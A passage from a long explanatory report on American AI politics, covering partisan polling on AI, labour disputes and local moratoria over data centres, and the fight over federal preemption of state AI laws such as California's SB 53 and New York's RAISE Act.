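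| Poor conditions for workers who label data | People suffer for a useless product | People suffer for a useful one |
| Use of power and water | The resources are wasted | The resources buy something, but demand probably grows |

The objections about jobs and ownership become more serious if AI works well. Marx took a similar view of machinery. The energy objection weakens most, because a useful product can justify using some electricity, though someone still has to decide who pays for it.

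Whether people think AI works affects their possible remedies more than their objections. Those who think it is a bubble can wait for it to burst, while those who think it works have to bargain, legislate or try to own some of it. Kagan-Kans's best argument is that waiting has become a substitute for a programme. A crash might not help the people who are waiting, because AI could survive it, as Britain's railways did when their shares collapsed in the late 1840s.

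Some left-wing writers used to be optimistic about technology. A contributor to Aftermath, a video game news site, replied to Kagan-Kans that disappointment with technology had helped turn the writer left-wing. The writer called Bastani's luxury communism a nice idea but said businesses were instead forcing AI on their workers and customers. The writer also claimed that people generally dislike AI whatever their politics, which pollsters have asked about in some detail.

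### Did the party gap reverse?

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series, having asked American adults since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, when only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

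In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025, the parties were about equally concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports figures of 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats in a survey of 5,023 adults. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026), who surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

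Polls from September 2026 look different. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives results from 2,140 adults interviewed by the polling centre AP-NORC between September 24 and 28. A few days earlier, YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) breaks the answers down by party. That poll included 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

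| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Because the questions differ, the table can't show by itself that the parties moved apart after 2025. A Republican could find AI worrying in daily life without calling its risks "very serious". A question that YouGov repeated is better evidence. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending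 humanity*.

This puts many liberal voters at odds with the writers who call such fears a sales pitch. These voters also seem to disagree with Bender and Hanna about jobs, since 71 per cent of all adults told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30 the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Young adults are also more worried about AI overall, with 55 per cent mainly concerned in 2026, up from 39 per cent in 2024. Young voters lean Democratic, so some of the change among Democrats may be a change among the young.

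In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on limiting environmental damage and on competing with other countries. The agreement on innovation means that a voter who says AI is moving too fast may still want the technology.

Opinion of the companies has split by party much more clearly. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. But doubts about who will gain extend beyond Democrats. Tech Policy Press reported that when researchers asked Californians who would benefit most from AI, nearly six in ten named corporations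 and the very rich, and fewer than one in five named working or middle-class families. One Republican-leaning voter told the researchers that anyone who didn't own the corporation was "screwed".

### Who uses AI at work

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, even if they distrust it more. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which draws on a Gallup panel of American workers, finds that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

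The difference turns out to have little to do with politics. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 40 per cent of graduates and 16 per cent of other workers use AI often, whichever party they support. If 60 per cent of Democratic workers are graduates but only 40 per cent of Republican workers are, then

Democrats: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 16 = 30.4 per cent

Republicans: 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 16 = 25.6 per cent

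The parties differ by almost five points even though a Democratic graduate and a Republican graduate behave identically. Bloom and Makridis found a similar pattern in real data. When they compared people with similar education, the party gap was too small to distinguish from chance. When they compared people who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more.

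Outside work, Democrats and Republicans used AI at nearly the same rate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 33 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans used it almost every day or many times. Kagan-Kans's worry that the left will abstain from the tools may apply to political consultants, but it doesn't describe Democratic voters.

In Gallup's data, Democratic and Republican workers were about equally likely through 2025 to see a risk of AI displacing them. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, and the researchers could not attribute it to education or occupation. They think beliefs about AI may be starting to divide by party faster than people's working lives do.

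### Beliefs about winners and losers

Voters worried about AI could want a tax on automation, retraining courses or fewer immigrants. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such preferences by what people think AI does to the economy. They used a November 2023 YouGov survey in which about 6,000 Americans and Canadians said whether they thought AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality.

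The researchers sorted people with latent class analysis, which looks for hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. For example, there might be two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent say AI will replace workers and 70 per cent say it will lower wages. In the other, 20 and 30 per cent do. If someone says both, the first group gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the chance that this person belongs to the first group is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90 per cent. The computer adjusts the groups until they fit everyone's answers as well as possible.

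The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* identifies four groups of Americans. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, and "Substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know. Substituters are more likely to support automation taxes, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer retraining and wage insurance, which partly makes up the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

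Substituters, who expect AI to replace workers, favour measures that would prevent job losses, while people who expect AI to help workers favour compensation. Substituters may doubt that compensation would arrive, as the coal miners of the 1950s had reason to, but the survey didn't test this. Their preferences also don't belong to a single party. A union might back the automation tax they favour, and Steve Bannon can back the limits on immigration.

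Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs already followed party lines to some extent. However, the partisan divide in 2023 was different from the one in 2026. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues describe an experiment in the same survey that asked people to compare generative AI with moving work abroad, under various combinations of job losses, job gains and price changes. American Democrats showed an especially strong preference for AI over offshoring, according to the summary *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*. Respondents also cared at least as much about prices as about jobs, which suggests that cheaper goods could win AI some support that forecasts of new jobs do not.

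### An experiment in seven countries

Pollsters usually ask about one goal at a time, so people can support both safety and innovation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. They showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare, and made them choose one from each pair.

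This was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features a computer assigns at random. Three features varied: whether the proposal aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. If people choose proposals with one feature more often than proposals with its opposite, the feature itself must be the reason, because random assignment makes the two groups of proposals alike, on average, in every other way.

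People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56 per cent of the time against 44. These figures understate the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 per cent of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Americans shared the preferences for safety and for government but had no clear preference between international and national rules.

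For AI in the workplace, however, people across the seven countries did not clearly prefer government rules to rules written by technology firms. This finding gives little support to unions that want legislation. The experiment did not offer collective bargaining, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred it to either.

Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to support government regulation more strongly. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and it made no difference to the kind of regulation people preferred. Neither ideology nor occupation affected whether people thought AI needed regulating at all. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had the strongest preference for safety.

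The experiment is strong evidence about the effects of the proposals' features, which the researchers assigned at random. It is weaker evidence about why people differ, because researchers can't randomly assign fear of AI, and someone who already wants regulation may describe AI as risky to justify it. Americans could also differ from the combined results for all seven countries, and a three-question scale about economics doesn't measure party loyalty.

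### Party cues, occupation or values?

Occupation explains who uses AI at work better than who fears it. Workers often fear for other people's jobs more than for their own. In a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, 24 per cent called AI a direct threat to their career, but 42 per cent called it a threat to jobs more broadly (EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*). People can get an opinion about the whole economy from the news or politicians as easily as from their own workplace.

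Long-held values don't explain when Democrats became wary of AI. If egalitarian or anti-corporate values were the cause, Democrats should have been more worried from the start, but for several years they were less worried than Republicans. Values may better explain particular complaints. Democrats care more about the environment in general, which probably explains some of the partisan disagreement over AI's environmental damage.

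Party cues, the positions that people pick up from politicians they trust, fit the timing better. Liberals became more afraid of AI, and Democrats less favourable towards OpenAI, in the years when prominent technology investors backed Donald Trump and his administration supported the industry. In February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents as a reversal. Supporters of regulation are more likely to distrust regulators whom Trump appoints than to have lost faith in regulators generally. In a Pew survey of March 2025, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 per cent trusted the United States.

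None of these surveys can show whether a Democrat who turned against OpenAI, for example, was following Democratic politicians or had watched the same news and reached the same conclusion independently. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that vary what candidates say about AI, and researchers have begun to run them. Party loyalty does not yet determine most people's views on AI. More than half of Republicans say AI is developing too quickly, even though a Republican president wants it to move faster, and 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle it.

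## Data centres: construction unions against other opponents and allies

Public unease about AI has had its clearest effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Most people have no vote on what a chatbot does, but a data centre needs land, a power line and usually a permit from a local council. *Construction's Data Center Gamble* (Erlich, 2026) cites surveys by the news site Heatmap in which opinion swung by 61 points in a year. By August 2026, three quarters of Americans opposed building more data centres. More than 800 groups in 49 states were by then fighting about 1,500 planned sites, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

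### What each group wants

| Group | Main demand | Usual position on new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Stable power bills, enough water, no noise | Opposed |
| Environmental groups | Lower emissions, no new gas plants | Opposed, or in favour of clean-power rules |
| Building trades | Years of well-paid construction work | In favour |
| Other unions | Protection from replacement and surveillance | Divided, with several calling for limits |
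| Local governments | Tax revenue | Once welcoming, now often wary |

Many of the residents who oppose data centres are conservatives. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 in November to keep its pause on data centres until June 2027. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, courted the industry for years, then halted approvals in August and said the companies had "dug their own grave". Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and tightened the rules for data centres a year later.

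A farmer who wants to protect cropland and a socialist who distrusts Amazon can defeat the same rezoning without agreeing on anything else, including who should own AI or where the electricity should come from. A pro-technology coalition is much harder to assemble because it has to settle such questions before anyone builds.

### Bills, water and jobs

With data centres, Americans worry more about electricity prices and blackouts than about lost jobs, according to a Politico poll cited in Construction Executive's *Data Center Debate*. The evidence on prices is mixed. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated that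 data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power stations for one year.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing plants and lines can supply them, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines, the charge rises to 12 cents. Other customers still pay 10 cents if the data centre pays the whole $50 million and nothing towards the old costs. PJM had little spare capacity, and its auctions pay every power station the same price, so extra demand there raised costs even for people far from any data centre.

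Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that they were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

The commission was less worried about water. Most of Virginia's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Nationally, the Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, while the power stations supplying them consumed about 211 billion. Even if the national total is small, data centres' water use can be a serious local problem, as in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google used more than a quarter of the water supply in 2021.

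Construction unions and towns misunderstand each other over data centres because they count different jobs. The Virginia commission estimates that a typical large building needs about 1,500 construction workers at the peak and about 50 permanent staff. Towns count the permanent jobs, while electricians count the construction jobs and expect as many again at the next site, if one is built. Don Slaiman, an official of the electricians' union, the IBEW, told Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, that the union's contracts run years ahead and that members will keep upgrading the equipment.

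Tax revenue varies just as much. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the centres provided between less than 1 per cent and 31 per cent of local revenue. States often offer large tax breaks to attract them. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* puts the average at almost $2 million per job. The institute campaigns against the industry, and the figure depends heavily on which jobs are counted, but it isn't surprising when each building has 50 permanent staff.

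### Why the unions disagree

Union members do about a third of data-centre construction, three times their share of all building work, according to a contractors' survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), by Ginny Hogan. In April the federation North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a campus in Michigan. About 700 of its members were soon working there. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium.

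Some construction union members dislike data centre work. Keith Brower Brown interviewed members of nine union locals for Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). A steward on an Amazon site described 58-hour weeks with crews crowded together. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, where data centres provide 60 per cent of her local's work, complained that there were almost no experienced electricians to train her. Both used false names because their officers don't want public criticism. Nine locals are a small sample, but the complaints matter because the unions defend these projects as a source of careers.

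National leaders of the office workers', flight attendants' and nurses' unions want limits on data centres, mainly because employers use AI to monitor and replace staff. About half a dozen union leaders from the AFL-CIO, the federation to which NABTU also belongs, stood with Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a national moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

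The AFL-CIO has concentrated on how employers use AI, which its members can agree on. Its president, Liz Shuler, describes them as "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology. In its survey of 1,200 workers, 95 per cent wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay. Few people would tell a union otherwise, so the figure is a poor guide to what workers would give up for such a rule. The federation is asking state legislatures to restrict the surveillance of workers and to require human oversight of AI decisions about health care. A California bill would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to dismiss or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that unions should instead press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers. Unions would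 then be trading a legal right for the kind of promise that served the coal miners badly.

The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers and are outside the AFL-CIO, have a narrower and more drastic demand. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to require a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and driverless lorry. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, says in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) that the whole value of a robotaxi lies in getting rid of the driver. If he is right, the Teamsters' rule removes most of the saving and leaves little for the union and the companies to share. In 1960 the longshoremen gave up a similar rule about crew sizes in exchange for secure pay. The Teamsters may be holding out for something comparable, but they have not said what they would accept.

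The companies reply that driverless vehicles will save lives. Waymo reports in its own studies far fewer injuries per mile than with human drivers, which is a serious argument for robotaxis in the cities where it operates. The argument is weaker for heavy lorries, which have a much shorter driverless record.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

In September 2026, five construction unions joined some of the companies that pay for data centres in a campaign against moratoria on building them. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, insulators and ironworkers. The joint group, called the American Infrastructure Alliance, will begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana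 and South Carolina. It hopes to agree standards, instead of bans, with state and local officials in 2027.

The companies have money that the unions lack, and the unions have members who can turn up in work clothes at county hearings when the companies seek permits. Some unions have also threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose the projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

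In the Alliance's poll in Ohio, 67 per cent of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of data centres and 18 per cent a favourable one. Opinion reversed when the question described data centres that pledged to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes. The poll gives a rough idea of what residents would want in exchange for a data centre, but it can't predict a vote on a real one, because the Alliance sponsored it and the question mentioned no drawbacks.

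The Alliance comes closer to a working pro-technology coalition than anything left accelerationists built, because its members expect definite gains and can put many of them in contracts. But it is narrow. Michael Coleman, the sheet metal workers' president, wants "workers and communities" to have a say, but every member Nichols names is a company or a construction union. Residents and office workers, who expect to be worse off, are outside the coalition.

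The companies' loyalty to the unions is also uncertain. Two thirds of data-centre construction is non-union, and Hogan has written about Meta's attempts to avoid union labour. Tech executives began seeking the unions' support once local protests threatened data-centre permits, so the building trades owe part of their bargaining power to the protesters they oppose.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres of public land to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data centre called Project Blue. Beale asked the neighbouring city of Tucson to annex the site so that the city's utility could supply recycled water for cooling. Business groups and construction unions supported the plan. Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition to fight it, and the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) joined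 the campaign.

After weeks of crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously on August 6 against annexation. "We really thought we had won," Lee Ziesche, a co-chair of the Tucson DSA, recalls in Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026).

Beale kept its site in the county and redesigned the buildings to use air cooling, which needs hardly any water but more electricity. State regulators approved its power supply agreement in December. By the following May, national unions had negotiated a labour agreement for the campus. Fortune (2026) lists that agreement beside the one in Michigan.

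The opponents saved the water. But the city had no other leverage over the project, and by refusing annexation it gave up the chance to write conditions into an agreement. It is unclear whether Tucson would have got good terms, since many residents thought officials had negotiated too secretively to be trusted to secure them.

Construction unions had more success in Maine, where Fortune reported that they lobbied against a proposed statewide moratorium. The legislature still passed one, lasting until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026 because it did not exempt a project in the town of Jay.

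### Moratoria and the midterms

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and on July 14 she issued a narrower order instead. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* explains that the order pauses environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts while officials study the effects and draft terms for host communities. She was giving up little, because New York had almost no large data centres.

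By early December five states had suspended data centre approvals and 14 more were considering it, according to Labor Notes. About 700 cities and counties had bans or area-wide pauses. The count exaggerates the effect on construction. When just over 300 local bans were in place, they had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Boise, Idaho, imposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the midterms, although Greenwood notes that nobody had applied to build one there. Still, a tally of delayed projects omits those that developers never proposed because they expected a fight.

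In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. Passing those laws could take years, whereas a town usually lifts its moratorium once it has written zoning rules, so the building trades have good reason to treat the bill as a ban. This bill is separate from Sanders's later one to stop the development of superintelligence.

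Data centres featured in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertising before the November midterms, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). In Texas, Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet, and that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Voters had many other reasons to choose these candidates, so their victories are weak evidence of opposition to data centres.

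The local ballot measures are better evidence. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, had counted 47 measures on data centres in 2026 by the day after the midterms, and the side that wanted tighter control won 46. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton et al., 2026) found that 77 per cent of about 266,000 voters favoured restrictions. That averages under 6,000 votes per measure, mostly in places where opponents had already organised. But Ohio passed most of its 21 measures easily, even though an industry-backed group with $50 million had chosen the state for one of its first campaigns, according to Axios (2026).

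### A pause or a list of conditions?

The main alternative to a moratorium is conditional approval, under which a company may build if it pays for its own power, hires union labour and gives the host community something in return. A Michigan bill would block local approval until the operator signs a binding agreement on matters such as hiring, water and grid costs. Robert Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, has proposed similar conditions for federal tax credits.

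| Group | Under a moratorium | Under conditional approval |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Avoid the harm for now, and forgo the revenue | Gain if the terms cover grid costs, but still live beside the site |
| Environmental groups | Gain while it lasts | Lose if companies supply their own power from gas |
| Building trades | Lose work | Gain guaranteed union jobs |
| Other unions | Gain bargaining power, but little protection | Gain nothing unless the terms cover the use of AI |
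| Local governments | Lose revenue | Gain revenue, and risk voters' anger |
| AI companies | Lose time, or build elsewhere | Pay more for a surer permit |

Other unions gain little from a local moratorium. A hospital in Boise can run its scheduling software on computers in Ohio, so a moratorium in Boise does nothing for the city's nurses. Slaiman similarly argues that if construction unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker.

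Conditions on data centres work only if they are enforced. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others promised at the White House to pay for the new power and grid upgrades their data centres need, but the pledge has no legal force. Ohio's regulators had gone further in 2025, requiring new data centres served by one large utility to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Requests for connections fell by more than half, probably because many had been speculative.

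Money alone may not be enough either. A developer in Maryland offered $110 million for schools and amenities, a record according to Labor Notes, but local politicians still shelved its plan.

Moratoria carry legal risks. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its pause after two weeks when a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties have no zoning power. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, expects many pauses to end once permanent rules are ready, and tells its clients to focus more on the rules than on the pause. Opponents and supporters of moratoria may therefore end up negotiating over the same conditions.

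### What the two sides of labour could trade

Hogan argues in her Jacobin article that the building trades could use that negotiation to help other workers. AI companies need the trades' labour and, now that the public has turned against data centres, their political support. She thinks the trades can ask for safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits in return. The organiser Stephen Lerner goes further in *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, published by In These Times, and wants the whole labour movement to join the opponents.

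Lerner is asking electricians to give up work they can count on to protect jobs that other people might lose. Under Hogan's proposal, they would give up less, but they would still be using their bargaining power for other unions' members, so they would need something in return. Other unions could offer to stop opposing union-built projects that protect households from higher bills. The trades could then lobby for the AFL-CIO's workplace legislation as hard as they now lobby against moratoria.

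Labor Notes reported in December that some senior construction union officers had begun to compromise as more places refused permits. But construction unions in Illinois have resisted conditions as well as bans. Fortune reported in May that they had lobbied against proposed standards that would make data centres supply their own energy.

The order of events would matter too. Once a data centre is running, the electricians have been paid and the company no longer needs anyone's support at a hearing. A nurses' union that had dropped its objections in exchange for later help with a bill would have no way to make them keep their promise. It would be wise to insist that the bill be passed, or a contract signed, before the council votes on the permit.

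## The fight over overriding state AI laws

People who only want to keep an existing law can work together without the trust that the nurses and electricians would need to trade, because they win if nothing changes. In 2025 Republican leaders tried twice to pass preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws or bars states from making them. States had written most of the AI rules in force because Congress had passed few, and AI companies complained about having to follow fifty different sets. Both attempts failed against opponents ranging from Steve Bannon to the Teamsters.

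Like the opponents of a data centre, these groups needed to agree only on what they opposed. Suppose ten state laws each have one group of defenders. A bill that overrides all ten gives every group a reason to fight it, even if each would accept losing the other nine. If the sponsors exempt eight of the laws, they face only two opponents. Exemptions were therefore the obvious way to pass preemption, and its sponsors soon tried them.

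### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause when she voted for the bill, and would have voted against the bill had she known. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress opposing the clause, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June.

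In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any exempted law. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

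The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause once he knew he had lost. Republicans could lose only three of their own votes on the budget bill, so a few determined senators were enough to defeat preemption.

### What each opponent was protecting

Many of these laws concern everyday uses of AI. A smaller group covers frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, and aims to prevent disasters. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Congress overrode only the frontier laws, as several bills proposed in 2026.

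| Opponent | State laws it wanted to keep | If Congress overrode only frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Consumer protection laws that they enforce | Keep most of them |
| Child-safety groups | Rules for chatbots, bans on AI-made sexual images of children | Keep them |
| Musicians | Protection from copies of their voices | Keep it |
| Unions | Limits on AI in hiring, dismissal and surveillance | Keep them |
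| AI safety advocates | Safety rules for frontier models | Lose them |
| Populist right | Child-safety laws, and state power over large technology companies | Keep the laws, lose some of the power |

Safety advocates were in the weakest position in 2025 because the laws they cared about most were still bills, so they needed allies who had other interests to defend.

Some of those allies would also accept a federal law that replaced the state ones. Blackburn had never objected to overriding state laws in principle. A few months after she blocked the first attempt, she proposed her own national AI law, with federal protections for children and artists.

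### The second attempt and Trump's order

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Quinlan (*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025) reported that they were circulating the language again, less than five months after the Senate vote. The leaders gave up in early December for lack of support.

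Trump then acted on his own, ordering the Justice Department on December 11 to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave child-safety rules alone.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has made that argument against every federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the White House can pressure state legislators, as it did when it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*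 (2026) reports that Fiefia instead campaigned against "tech oligarch" money and won his race for the state Senate.

### What California and New York gave up

While Congress argued, the two states with the most ambitious frontier AI bills were weakening them to get them signed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster.

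The screen actors' union and AI safety groups supported SB 1047. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, worried that it was too broad and would stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener built a smaller bill, SB 53, around their report. He dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on risky releases. The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the main duties begin. Anthropic endorsed the bill,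 and Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, welcomed the new law after it was signed. Andreessen Horowitz still wanted a national law instead.

New York's RAISE Act went through the same process in six months. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They gave up the release ban and accepted lower maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and gained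 a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law, which takes effect in January 2027.

In both states, sponsors replaced the power to stop a release with a duty to disclose. This won over governors and most large developers. It also left safety advocates with less to lose from preemption, since Congress could write a disclosure rule as easily as California could.

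### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). The most serious attempt to replace state AI rules with federal ones was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a draft on June 4. Illinois had passed its own frontier AI bill only weeks earlier, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

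The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would have undergone audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

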